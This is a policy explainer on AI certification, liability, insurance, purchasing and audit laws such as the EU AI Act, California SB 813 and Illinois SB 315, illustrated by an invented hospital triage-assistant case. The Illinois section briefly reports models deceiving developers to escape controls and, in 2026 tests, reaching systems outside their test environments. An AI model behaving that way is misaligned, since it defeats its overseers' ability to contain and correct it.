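A product certificate can also state what customers must do. Certifiers of electrical equipment for places with explosive gas add an X to a certificate's number when special conditions apply. The conditions might limit the surrounding temperature or require staff to clean a plastic cover with a damp cloth to prevent a static spark. A certificate for the triage assistant could similarly be limited to adult patients, one version of the model, and departments with a senior clinician on call.

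If a hospital breaks one of these conditions, the certifier can do little to the hospital directly, because its agreement is with the software firm. The certifier may never learn of the breach. The certificate normally remains valid for other customers, but it is no longer evidence that the assistant is safe in that hospital.

Any penalty has to come from elsewhere. The software firm's contract might allow it to suspend the service or refuse compensation, and a court might treat the breach as a sign of carelessness. A law can also make the conditions binding. The American electrical code, for example, requires people to install and use certified equipment according to the instructions that come with its certification, so a local inspector can reject a badly installed appliance even if it carries the UL mark.

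A developer could abuse conditions by attaching so many that no busy emergency department would meet them all, then blaming the customer for whichever one it broke. A certifier can make this harder by testing the product in a realistic workplace and rejecting any condition that ordinary customers could not meet. It can also ask the developer how often customers break the conditions. If half the customers break the same condition, the product probably needs to change.

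### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides duties by statute, so the division does not depend on what the parties negotiate. Its most detailed rules, which the EU has postponed, cover high-risk systems, including those that triage emergency patients.

| Developer (the Act's "provider") | Deployer |
|---|---|
| Manages risks, including foreseeable misuse | Uses the system according to the instructions |
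| Tests the system and has it assessed before sale, in some cases by a notified body | Makes sure the input data it controls suits the purpose |
| Designs the system so that people can oversee it | Assigns oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it |
| Writes instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy and known limits | Monitors the system and keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |
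| Monitors the system after sale and reports serious incidents | Suspends use and informs the developer and the authorities if it suspects a serious risk |

Either party can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, although smaller companies have lower limits. Each member state decides how far fines apply to public bodies, which could include public hospitals. The Act places no comparable duties on a nurse who uses the system as a hospital employee.

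The developer of a general-purpose model must provide firms that build on it with documentation of what the model can and cannot do. The maker of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with its component suppliers that specifies the information and technical access they will provide.

A company's role can change after the sale. Under Article 25, a deployer, distributor or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties, in any of three situations:

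- It puts its own name or trademark on the system. A hospital group might sell the triage assistant to clinics under its own brand, for example. The Act leaves room for the companies to allocate the obligations differently by contract.
- It makes a substantial modification, and the system remains high-risk. A modification is substantial if the original assessment did not plan for it and it either affects compliance or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. Retraining the assistant on a hospital's own records could qualify.
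- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. A hospital that sets up an ordinary office chatbot to rank emergency patients would probably do this.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system. It must still give the new provider the necessary information, technical access and help, unless it clearly specified that its system should not be turned into a high-risk one. The developer of the office chatbot could put this restriction in its terms, which would leave the hospital with a provider's duties but no right to the developer's help.

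The rule makes responsibility more predictable by basing it on what a company does to the system. A hospital can find out in advance that rebranding the assistant will make the hospital the provider. It is harder to predict whether a change counts as substantial, and the parties may learn this only from a regulator or a court.

### A matrix for the hospital

The hospital, the software firm and the model developer could combine these methods in their own matrix. This invented example covers four tasks, and its evidence column comes from the payment-card sample.

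| Task | Model developer | Software firm | Hospital | Nurse | Evidence for the certifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updating the model | Gives 30 days' notice and keeps the old version available | Retests the assistant before switching | Approves the switch | No duty | Notices and dated test results |
| Keeping within scope | States the model's known limits | Tests the assistant on adults and displays the age limit | Uses it only for adults | Assesses children without it | A sample of triage records |
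| Handling warnings | No duty | Gives reasons and limits false alarms | Provides training and a senior clinician on call | Acts on each warning or records why not | Simulated cases and warning logs |
| Finding missed emergencies | Investigates faults in the model | Investigates reports and alerts other hospitals | Compares priorities with diagnoses every month | Reports doubtful suggestions | The monthly comparisons |

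The table becomes binding only when the parties write it into their agreements. The model developer would accept its duties in its contract with the software firm, and the firm would accept its own in its contract with the hospital. The hospital's procedures would set out the nurse's duties. The certifier would check the evidence regularly, ideally before anyone was hurt.

In the original case, suppose the model developer's update made the model worse at recognising the man's symptoms. If the developer gave no notice, it broke its contract with the software firm. If it gave notice and the firm did not retest, the firm is responsible to the hospital. If the firm retested properly and still missed the fault, everyone would have done what the matrix required, and the parties would need a separate rule, in a contract or in the law on defective products, to decide who bears the loss.

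The patient may well sue the hospital first, since it is the only party he dealt with. The hospital could then try to recover the money from the software firm, and the firm from the model developer. But software contracts commonly cap what a supplier must pay, and a matrix that names the responsible party does not remove the cap, so the hospital could end up bearing most of the cost of somebody else's fault.

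Responsibility for use outside the certified scope is easier to trace. If the certificate covers only adults, but the hospital uses the assistant on a 14-year-old and it misses a serious infection, the hospital is responsible for that choice under its contract and, once the relevant rules apply, under the AI Act's duty to follow instructions. The software firm would share the blame if its sales staff had demonstrated the assistant on children or if it had hidden the age limit deep in a manual. If the hospital had modified the assistant to handle children, it could also have become the provider under EU law. A certifier that sampled the triage records could have found the patients under 18 before any of them was harmed.

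Now suppose the assistant correctly warns that pain in the jaw may mean a heart attack, and the nurse dismisses the warning without recording a reason. The nurse answers to the hospital and perhaps to a professional regulator. The hospital would usually have to compensate the patient, because many legal systems make employers liable for their employees' negligence at work. But the warning log could provide evidence that others are also at fault. If the same warning appears for half of all patients and nurses nearly always dismiss it, the software firm has failed to limit false alarms. If the nurse had asked for a senior clinician and none was on call, the hospital has failed in its own duty.

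A certifier's records would help settle each of these disputes, but the certifier would not decide them. A court could find that a party acted carelessly even if it had performed every duty in its column.

### Where responsibility is harder to divide

Parts that are safe on their own can be unsafe when combined. Suppose the assistant passes tests that use full descriptions of symptoms, and the hospital's records system works exactly as its certificate requires. When the hospital connects them, the records system passes on only the first 200 characters of each description, which cuts off the mention of pain in the patient's jaw. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole system or organisation from an assessment of one part.

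The remedy is to make one party responsible for testing the parts together, and the experts' proposed role of integrator would fit. The AI Act makes the provider responsible for the system it sells, but the hospital may connect the parts later, so the matrix needs another row for tests after installation. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to state the assumptions they depend on. If the certificate said that the assistant must receive the full description, the hospital's technicians would have a clear warning, though any assumption that nobody thought to write down would still go unchecked.

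Open-weight models raise a different difficulty because their developers publish the trained parameters, and anyone who accepts the licence can download and run them. The software firm could build its assistant on such a model without the developer knowing. Open licences typically disclaim any warranty, and the developer has not promised to give notice, investigate faults or answer questions, so most of its column in the matrix would be empty.

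The software firm would have to take over those duties and test the model as if it were its own. This is easier in one respect, because a downloaded model changes only when the firm changes it. The surprise update in the hospital case could not have happened with such a model. A certifier could also examine the parameters directly. But neither the firm nor the certifier could make the developer reveal its training data or repair a fault.

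The AI Act gives the firm limited help. It exempts many developers of open-source models from having to give documentation to firms that build on them, but not developers whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act also requires a written agreement between the maker of a high-risk system and its suppliers, which is hard to apply to open-source general-purpose models. Their developers are not exempt, as suppliers of other open-source components are, but it is unclear how a developer could make such an agreement with thousands of strangers who download its model.

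AI agents, which carry out tasks by using other software, may not have a fixed list of suppliers. Suppose the triage assistant could also book heart tests. It might contact another company's scheduling service, whose agent chooses a third company's clinic and books an appointment. A matrix written in advance cannot name companies that the agents select during the task. For chains of suppliers, PCI DSS requires each customer to keep a list of its suppliers and each supplier to monitor its subcontractors. That works when people choose suppliers and sign contracts with them, but an agent can choose a new supplier in seconds.

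The software firm could restrict its agent to approved services that have accepted written duties, and a certifier could test whether the restriction holds. This would make the agent less flexible, which may be acceptable for an agent in an emergency department but not for one that searches the whole web for cheap flights. For more open uses, the simplest rule would hold the company that operates the agent responsible to its customers for the services the agent selects. The company could then try to recover its losses from those services. Identifying which service had failed would require logs of each request and reply.

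Users are the easiest to blame because they act last. The nurse in the original case might have caught the mistake, since pain in the jaw and upper abdomen is a known sign of a heart attack. But the hospital had introduced the assistant because it lacked senior staff at night, so it would be unfair to rely on the nurse to supply a senior colleague's experience whenever the assistant was wrong.

Under PCI DSS, responsibility for encrypted card data generally stays with whoever can decrypt it or affect its security. A company that only stores the encrypted data, without the keys, may be able to exclude it from its own assessment, but must still control access to the storage. By the same reasoning, a nurse should answer for overlooking a clear warning that came in time to act on, but not for a fault hidden inside the model.

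A certifier can test whether nurses can catch the assistant's mistakes. It could plant wrong suggestions in a simulated night shift, with the usual staffing and number of patients, and count how many the nurses correct. If most nurses miss them, the matrix should not list the nurse as the safeguard. Either the software firm would have to improve the assistant or what it shows on screen, or the hospital would have to put a senior clinician back on the night shift.

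## What does a certificate change in court, in insurance and in purchasing?

If the man whose heart attack the triage assistant missed sues the software firm, the firm may show the court a certificate for the assistant. Depending on the law, the certificate could be one piece of evidence among many, or it could end his case. Outside court, an insurer may charge less to cover a certified product, and a hospital may refuse to buy an uncertified one.

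### Four possible effects in court

In an ordinary negligence suit, the injured person has to show that the firm probably took less care than a reasonable firm would have, and that this caused the injury. Lawmakers can let a certificate affect this burden of proof in four ways, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Effect | What the certificate does | What the patient must still do |
|---|---|---|
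| Evidence of care | The court weighs it with everything else | Prove carelessness in the usual way |
| Rebuttable presumption | The court assumes the firm was careful until the patient disproves it | Produce contrary evidence, as strong as the statute demands |
| Affirmative defence | It defeats the claim, even a well-proved one, once the firm proves the defence's conditions | Show that the firm did not meet a condition, or that an exception applies |
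| Immunity | It bars the claim | Show that the claim falls outside the immunity |

A certificate can serve as evidence of care without any new law. Courts already consider whether a defendant followed industry practice, but they do not have to accept that the practice was good enough. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case from 1932, two tugs lost their barges in a storm after missing weather warnings because they had no working radios. Although few tug owners supplied radios at the time, the court held the owner responsible, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

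A rebuttable presumption can be weaker than it sounds. The patient already has to prove carelessness, so if the presumption disappears when he offers credible evidence, he has to do little more than he would without it. The presumption matters much more if the law also requires stronger evidence than usual.

Ohio's House Bill 628 would presume a defendant not liable if a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO), a private assessor, had verified the AI product (Maisva, 2026, *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis*). The presumption would apply only if the injury arose from a risk that the IVO had checked. To overcome it, the plaintiff would need "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than the usual "more likely than not", that the defendant had committed one of several listed faults and that this fault had caused the injury. The faults include recklessness, misleading the IVO, hiding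 newly discovered risks and ignoring corrections the IVO had ordered.

Ordinary carelessness is not on the list, so the patient would probably lose if the software firm had reported the model update to its IVO and then retested the assistant carelessly. He might win if the firm had hidden the update. The bill calls this a presumption, but it would protect firms more than some affirmative defences do. *House Bill 628* (Ohio House of Representatives, 2026) lists committee hearings on the bill in March 2026.

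Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 already provides an affirmative defence for computer security. A business that suffers a data breach can defeat a claim that its security was inadequate by proving that it had and followed a written security programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as NIST's or the ISO 27000 family. Smaller firms may have simpler programmes, and businesses have a year to update their programmes when a framework changes. The defence does not cover claims for breach of contract.

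The Ohio Act does not require a certificate. An independent assessment would help a business prove its case, but the court still examines what the business did. If a certificate alone were enough for a defence, the certifier would make that judgement instead of the court. California considered such a defence for AI.

### How SB 813 lost its presumption

Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent assessment of AI, sponsored the California bill, SB 813, and hoped to become one of its certifiers. The March 2025 text gave any defendant an affirmative defence against a claim for personal injury or property damage if a state-designated certifier had certified the AI product at the time. The only exception was intentional misconduct.

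The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) called this "near total immunity." Committee staff gave the hypothetical example of a company that noticed serious safety problems in certified self-driving software and put the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could sue neither the company nor the developer. The staff also thought deployers would have a reason not to look for dangers, because a company that knew of one might appear to have caused harm intentionally.

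Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents lawyers for injured people, argued that the clause was unnecessary because developers could already cite their compliance with good standards in court, and that injured people should not lose their rights because a certifier wrote bad ones. Three advocacy groups added that a developer would keep its protection even while the state was removing its certifier's designation.

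The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. It protected only developers, so a hospital using a certified product would not have benefited. The protection was also weak. According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a claimant could overcome the presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. The clause was meant to make the law more certain, but the committee's staff expected that it might lead to more complex court proceedings.

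In October 2025 Fathom's co-founder told Axios that a refined bill would change the type of legal protection (*Bill spotlight*). Amendments of 5 January 2026 then removed the presumption, and the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) gives no reason. Consumer Attorneys of California still opposed the bill, and TechNet, a technology trade association, now objected that the scheme "lacks clear incentives". The public analyses show who pressed for the earlier change from a defence to a presumption, but not who had the presumption removed.

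A weaker clause followed in July. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) attributes it to feedback from unnamed stakeholders. By then Consumer Attorneys of California was no longer listed as an opponent.

The law enacted in September 2026 kept the clause, and its text appears in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). In a suit over harm from AI, the fact that someone has performed an audit under a standard identified by the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The clause covers companies that use or modify AI as well as those that develop it. It doesn't specify which side the audit should help, so a patient could cite one that had found a fault the firm never fixed. Courts could probably have considered such audits anyway, so the clause mainly removes any doubt that they may.

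### Presumptions in EU law

The EU's AI Act creates a "presumption of conformity" that applies mainly in dealings with regulators. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the European Commission's request, and the Commission lists approved ones in the EU's Official Journal. Under Article 40, regulators must presume that a high-risk system built to a listed standard meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. The presumption comes from following the standard, with or without a certificate, and a regulator can rebut it by showing that the system falls short. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not create the presumption by itself.

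The EU's new Product Liability Directive, not the presumption of conformity, governs compensation for people injured by products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were careful. In Europe, the patient could sue the software firm under these rules without having a contract with it. He could also sue the model developer if its model was a defective component. Neither company could limit its liability to him by contract.

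The patient would still have to prove that the assistant was defective and that the defect harmed him, but the directive makes this easier. Once he presents a plausible case, the court can order the firm to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume a defect if the firm refuses, or if he shows that the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. It must also presume a defect if he shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

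Manufacturers that comply with safety rules get no matching presumption in their favour. A certificate could help the software firm show that the assistant was as safe as the public was entitled to expect. But a certificate showing only that the firm had been careful could not defeat the claim, because the patient does not have to prove carelessness.

### Should certified developers get legal protection?

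*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues for giving certified developers legal protection. A government commission would license several private certifiers, and developers could choose whether to join one. The certifier would audit its members every year. Members would get a safe harbour from liability when other people misused their models, but would lose it if they behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence.

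Ball's safe harbour is narrower than the original SB 813. If a fraudster used a certified model to impersonate a bank, the victims could not normally sue the model's developer. But the nurse used the triage assistant as intended, so it would not protect the software firm from the patient's claim.

Ball's argument depends on three premises. The first is that developers need more certainty than the courts provide. Without legislation, he argues, judges and juries with no particular expertise would write the first real safety standards for AI, guided by whichever cases happened to reach them. Claimants would also tend to sue the company with the most money. Ball gives the example of Manus, an AI agent sold by a Chinese start-up and built partly on a model from Anthropic. Anyone harmed by a company using Manus would have found Anthropic the easiest target, however little it had contributed to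 the harm. He compares AI to the telephone network, whose operators do not have to compensate victims of telephone fraud.

The telephone comparison supports regulation as well as protection, because Ball acknowledges that many industries with this protection are also among the most heavily regulated. His safe harbour would also leave the uncertainty in place, since courts would still have to decide which developers had been grossly negligent. Weil (2024) rejects the premise in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, arguing that liability "directly addresses the core policy problem of frontier AI". A developer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it, including harm that no standard covers.

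The second premise, that protection will persuade developers to join, is plausible. Ball expects some companies to decline if lawmakers offer only a rebuttable presumption. But other rewards can work too. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff suggested that the trust of customers and government buyers might be enough, and government contracts were a common reason for getting a Cyber Essentials certificate. The advocacy groups that opposed SB 813 preferred compulsory regulation, which would remove the need for a reward.

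The third premise, that certified developers will be safer, is the hardest to establish. Certifiers that compete for clients may compete by being lenient. To discourage this, Ball proposes that when the government revokes a negligent certifier's licence, all its clients should lose their protection. A developer would then have reason to avoid a lax certifier, since it could lose its own safe harbour because of another client's disaster. Ball calls this "a blunt instrument", and it might be hard to use. A commission may hesitate to remove protection from several careful companies because of one careless one, especially if they are the country's leading AI developers.

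*Liability for misuse of models*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts Ball's general design but would have certifiers lose more if their work proved inadequate. They would deposit money in advance, which could then help pay victims. The essay would also cap the safe harbour. Ball suggests, as an option, ending full protection for property damage above $500 million. The essay proposes a limit of two or three times $23.8 million, its figure for the median American jury award among those over $10 million. Developers would then risk having to pay for large harms, but not for every small one.

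Some people who doubt that lawsuits can control AI still reject offering developers protection from liability in exchange for certification. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) argues that liability is inadequate and in some respects makes matters worse, partly because society relies on developers to discover the risks of their own models. He proposes regulation in advance, with government bodies or neutral experts who have the power to investigate developers. His proposal does not require giving developers protection from liability in return.

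### When protection makes products less safe

An invented example shows how much depends on the standard. Suppose a software firm's triage assistant would seriously injure ten patients a year if the firm took no precautions. Ordinary care costs $2 million a year and reduces the injuries to four. The firm's expected cost is:

*precautions + certification fee + injuries × (chance of losing in court × damages + legal fees)*

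Damages are $1 million per injury and legal fees are $250,000. A careless firm loses 60% of its cases, while a careful one loses 25%, because courts make mistakes. A certificate costs $500,000 a year, and a certified firm pays no damages or legal fees. The strong standard requires slightly more than ordinary care, and the weak standard requires much less.

| Yearly figures | No precautions, no certificate | Ordinary care, no certificate | Strong standard, certified | Weak standard, certified |
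|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precautions | $0 | $2.0m | $2.5m | $0.5m |
| Certification fee | $0 | $0 | $0.5m | $0.5m |
| Damages and legal fees | $8.5m | $2.0m | $0 | $0 |
| **Firm's total cost** | **$8.5m** | **$4.0m** | **$3.0m** | **$1.0m** |
| **Injuries** | **10** | **4** | **3** | **8** |

Without certification, the firm takes ordinary care because carelessness would cost it more than twice as much. If only the strong standard is available, the firm saves $1 million by getting certified, and one fewer patient is injured. If the weak standard is available, the firm saves $3 million and injuries double from four to eight. It has no financial reason to do more than the standard requires, and the injured patients get nothing from the firm.

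If courts treat the certificate only as evidence, a weak standard does less damage. Suppose a certificate reduces the chance of losing in court from 60% to 45% for a firm that meets only the weak standard, and from 25% to 10% for a firm that takes ordinary care. Meeting only the weak standard would now cost the firm $6.6 million a year, so it would still take ordinary care. But adding a certificate to ordinary care would save it only $100,000, which might not be worth the trouble. Lawmakers who want more firms to get certified have to offer stronger protection, and then the quality of the standard matters more.

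Protection also attracts few firms if they don't fear lawsuits. People harmed by AI may never learn that it was involved. If only one injury in ten led to a claim, a firm that took no precautions would expect to pay $850,000 a year. That is less than the $1 million cost of meeting even the weak standard, so the firm would have no financial reason to get certified. In such cases, lawmakers would have to make certification compulsory or rely on insurers and customers to demand it.

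### Insurance

Insurers can reward certified firms without a change in the law, but only if they are willing to cover AI. Ball recalls that uncertainty about liability in the 1980s made it hard for American makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment to buy insurance. Some insurers are now wary of AI for similar reasons. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business policies. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, has written a broader exclusion for policies such as those covering directors and professional mistakes. A hospital whose insurer adopts such a clause might not find out until after an injury that it has no cover.

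Other insurers sell policies specifically for AI. Since 2018, Munich Re has insured developers' promises about how well their systems perform, after its own specialists examine the system. Armilla, a Canadian company, arranges policies through the Lloyd's of London market that can pay out if a system's performance falls below the level found in an initial assessment. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which created AIUC-1, combines certification with insurance. An assessment affects whether a customer can get cover from these companies, but the insurer may require its own assessment or one against a standard it trusts.

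A certificate's effect on the price of insurance is harder to establish. To justify a discount, an insurer would want evidence that certified firms made fewer or smaller claims, and AI has no equivalent of the claims figures for Cyber Essentials. Until such figures exist, a discount for certified AI would be partly a guess or a way to attract customers. A certificate can also include insurance. Small British organisations that certify their whole business under Cyber Essentials can get up to £25,000 of cyber cover, which would be enough for a minor incident but too little for an injury such as a patient's permanent heart damage.

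A certificate that bars most legal claims could weaken insurers' influence, because insurers would have less to lose and less reason to check the certifier's work. *Liability for misuse of models* therefore proposes requiring developers to carry insurance for harms above the safe harbour's limit. Insurers would then study the test results, and developers would have reason to choose certifiers that insurers respect.

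### Purchasing

A hospital can make a certificate matter immediately by refusing to buy a triage assistant without one. Governments can do the same on a larger scale. American federal agencies, for example, generally buy cloud services authorised under FedRAMP, a programme that relies on independent security assessments, so suppliers that want this business have to get authorised.

Hospitals and other buyers should specify what a certificate must cover. If they only require a supplier to be "certified for AI", it could qualify with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that covers a different part of its business. The hospital needs a certificate whose scope includes the assistant, the version it will use and the patients it will treat. Public buyers in the EU must usually accept equivalent evidence, so they can't insist on one certifier's mark.

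The contract can also specify what happens after the sale. The software firm might have to report a suspended certificate within a day, switch the assistant off until the certifier had investigated, and refund the hospital if the certificate was not restored within a month. The hospital could also ask for a higher limit on compensation if the firm had misled the certifier. None of this requires an AI statute, and everyone would know the consequences before an injury occurred.

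A supplier that lies about an AI certificate to win a US federal contract could face a claim under the False Claims Act. Under the Act, a company that knowingly deceives the federal government to get paid can owe three times the government's losses, plus penalties. In 2022 the rocket engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne agreed to pay $9 million to settle allegations under the Act that it had misrepresented its compliance with cybersecurity requirements in federal contracts.

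Purchasing conditions work best for buyers with bargaining power. A national health service can make a large AI company accept an audit, while a single rural hospital may have to take the company's standard terms or do without the product. Small suppliers may also lose business to larger competitors that can more easily afford certificates. The patient has no part in these negotiations, and a refund to the hospital would not compensate him. He would still need an insurer willing to pay, or a court where the certificate did not bar his claim.

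## Which laws now call for independent assessment of AI?

Few laws yet require independent assessment of AI. New York City has required outside audits of some hiring software since 2023. Illinois will require them of the largest frontier developers from January 2028, and the EU will require notified bodies to assess some high-risk systems once its postponed rules apply. California has passed two laws on who may audit AI, but neither requires companies to hire an auditor. Virginia's HB 797 only orders a study. The White House has a voluntary agreement with six companies, and Congress has not passed its drafts.

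| Scheme | Who faces assessment | Assessor | Criteria | What the public sees | What follows from failure | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | An outside auditor that the developer chooses | The law's requirements, including the developer's own safety framework | A summary and a redacted report | Penalties of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation | January 2028 |
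| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Companies that volunteer | A registered auditor, which may also be a designated IVO | Methods that the IVO proposes to the state | Information about registered auditors | No penalty for the company, but the auditor can lose its status | 2028 for IVO rules, 2029 for the registry |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed | Company staff, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee | Whether the company's own controls work | Reports go to the board committee | No penalty | September 2026 |
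| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Developers | A notified body for some systems, the developer itself for most | The Act's requirements | Basic details in an EU database for most listed uses | No lawful sale, and fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | 2027 or 2028 |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers that use automated hiring tools | An independent auditor | Selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity, with no pass mark | A summary of the results | Fines of up to $500, then up to $1,500 per violation | July 2023 |

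### Illinois: annual audits for the largest developers

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, an Illinois law that requires third-party audits, on 6 July 2026, after votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). California and New York already required large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and Illinois copied most of its definitions from their laws. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no similar audit requirement in those two laws, although MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that advocates had pushed for more than those states enacted. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) sees a broader shift from disclosure to verification, but it is early to call this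 a trend when only one of the three states requires audits.

The Illinois bill, formally the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Any further training the developer does on an existing model counts towards the total. The audit duty applies to a developer of such a model if the developer and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company can work out both figures from its own records, so it should know in advance whether it needs an auditor.

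In the hospital case, the law might cover the model developer but would not cover the software firm or the hospital. Even the model developer's audit would have little to do with the man's heart attack, because the law addresses "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have caused the harm in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or by evading the control of its developer or user.

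#### What the auditor checks

From January 2028, a large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does to reduce that risk, and how it takes the results into account before release. It must also cover the security of unreleased models, the response to serious incidents, the use of outside assessors, and risks from models the developer uses only internally.

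The law lists these subjects but lets the developer decide what to promise about each. Suppose one developer promises in its framework that outside biologists will test every new model, then skips the test once. Its auditor should report a deviation. A second developer promises only to consider outside tests. It considers them each time, decides against them, and passes its audit, even though its model may be more dangerous than the first developer's.

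Several parts of the law limit this problem. Developers must publish their frameworks, so customers and journalists can compare them, and must explain any material change within 30 days. Frameworks must also describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. If those standards become stricter, the public will be able to see if a developer ignores them. But until someone sets a common minimum, a clean audit in Illinois will mostly show that a company followed its own framework.

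The audit covers the framework and the related duties to publish information, to send summaries of internal-use risks to the state, and not to mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. It does not directly cover the separate duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers. An auditor could find that a developer had a good written procedure for handling incidents without checking whether the developer had told the state about every incident it should have reported.

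#### Who can do the audit

The developer chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must list its conflicts of interest in the report. Unlike the international rules for certifiers, the law does not ban auditors from advising their clients. It also does not require a developer to change auditors after a certain number of years.

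Illinois requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" and experience working with people who understand the safety of frontier models. They must also follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. Accountants have well-established standards of this kind, but auditors of frontier AI do not yet have an equivalent that everyone accepts. Illinois also has no accreditor to check auditors' competence in advance. If a developer hires a weak auditor, the attorney general could later argue that the audit did not meet the law's requirements, but that audit would already have been the only independent check on the developer that year.

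The delay until 2028 gives the profession some time to prepare, roughly a year and a half according to MultiState. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) at the law firm Skadden, suggests that developers use the time to run a trial audit. This would help developers find gaps in their records and help auditors discover which parts of a framework are too vague to check.

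#### What the auditor sees and what everyone else sees

The auditor is entitled to all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law. The developer may require the auditor to read sensitive documents on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. Some of these documents could help someone steal a model or build a weapon, so strict handling is reasonable. But an auditor who cannot keep notes may find it hard to defend a critical finding that the developer disputes.

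The final report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations, and recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the power to make the framework work. The lead auditor signs the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish the full report and a summary. The developer can black out passages to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, or to comply with other laws, but must describe and justify what it has removed as far as those concerns allow.

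State officials can ask to see the report, but the developer may redact their copy on the same grounds as the public version. This is a serious weakness, because the public could more easily trust a redacted report if an official had read the full one. A state agency could have kept the full report confidential. The law exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public-records requests, but it does not clearly require developers to hand them over.

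#### What follows from a bad audit

A developer can face a penalty for not having an audit, not publishing the required documents, making misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or breaking its own framework. A bad audit report is not itself a violation, but it may give the attorney general evidence that the developer broke its framework. Only the attorney general can sue under the law, though people who have been harmed keep any rights they have under other laws.

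The penalties are small for companies of this size. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, which are 0.2% and 0.6% of the revenue of the smallest company the law covers. A developer that expected to earn much more than that by releasing a model early might decide to pay the penalty. The state cannot block the release because of a bad audit. Customers, insurers and investors will be able to read the published findings, and they may influence the developer more than the penalty does.

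Other duties begin in January 2027. Large developers must file a statement identifying their owners and contacts and pay a share of the law's running costs. The state will publish a list of those that have filed. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has occurred, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. From January 2029, the state will publish a yearly report that includes combined, anonymous information about these incidents.

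These reports could begin to supply the failure records that boiler insurers had and AI lacks, but the definition of an incident is narrow and mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. In 2026 Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed that models under test had reached computer systems outside their test environments. A company would probably not have to report such a case unless it injured somebody or met the deception rule. Illinois will therefore collect few reports of near misses, from which aviation regulators learn a great deal.

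### California: rules for auditors, but no duty to hire one

California's two laws of 9 September 2026 address how to tell whether an AI auditor is any good, a question Illinois left open. SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how an auditor can become a designated independent verification organisation (IVO). AB 1405 requires the same agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029.

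An auditor applying to become an IVO will have to show the agency its qualifications and explain which benchmarks, measurements and methods it proposes to use. The agency must consider whether the auditor has enough technical staff and is free of its clients' control. As in Illinois, clients can pay the IVO, but not on terms that depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, and these must take account of conflicts of interest, false statements, poor records and cybersecurity lapses. Every year, each IVO must send the agency and the legislature a summary of its methods and any relevant changes in its funding.

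The agency's job will resemble that of an accreditor such as UKAS. But the certifiers that UKAS accredits for ISO/IEC 42001 all work to that one standard, while California's IVOs can propose different methods. One might test a triage assistant on a thousand real patient records, while another interviews the software firm's managers. The agency could designate both if it judged that both had the necessary expertise, so a hospital would have to look beyond the designation to learn what each had done. The agency must align its criteria with existing auditing standards where practicable, which may narrow the differences.

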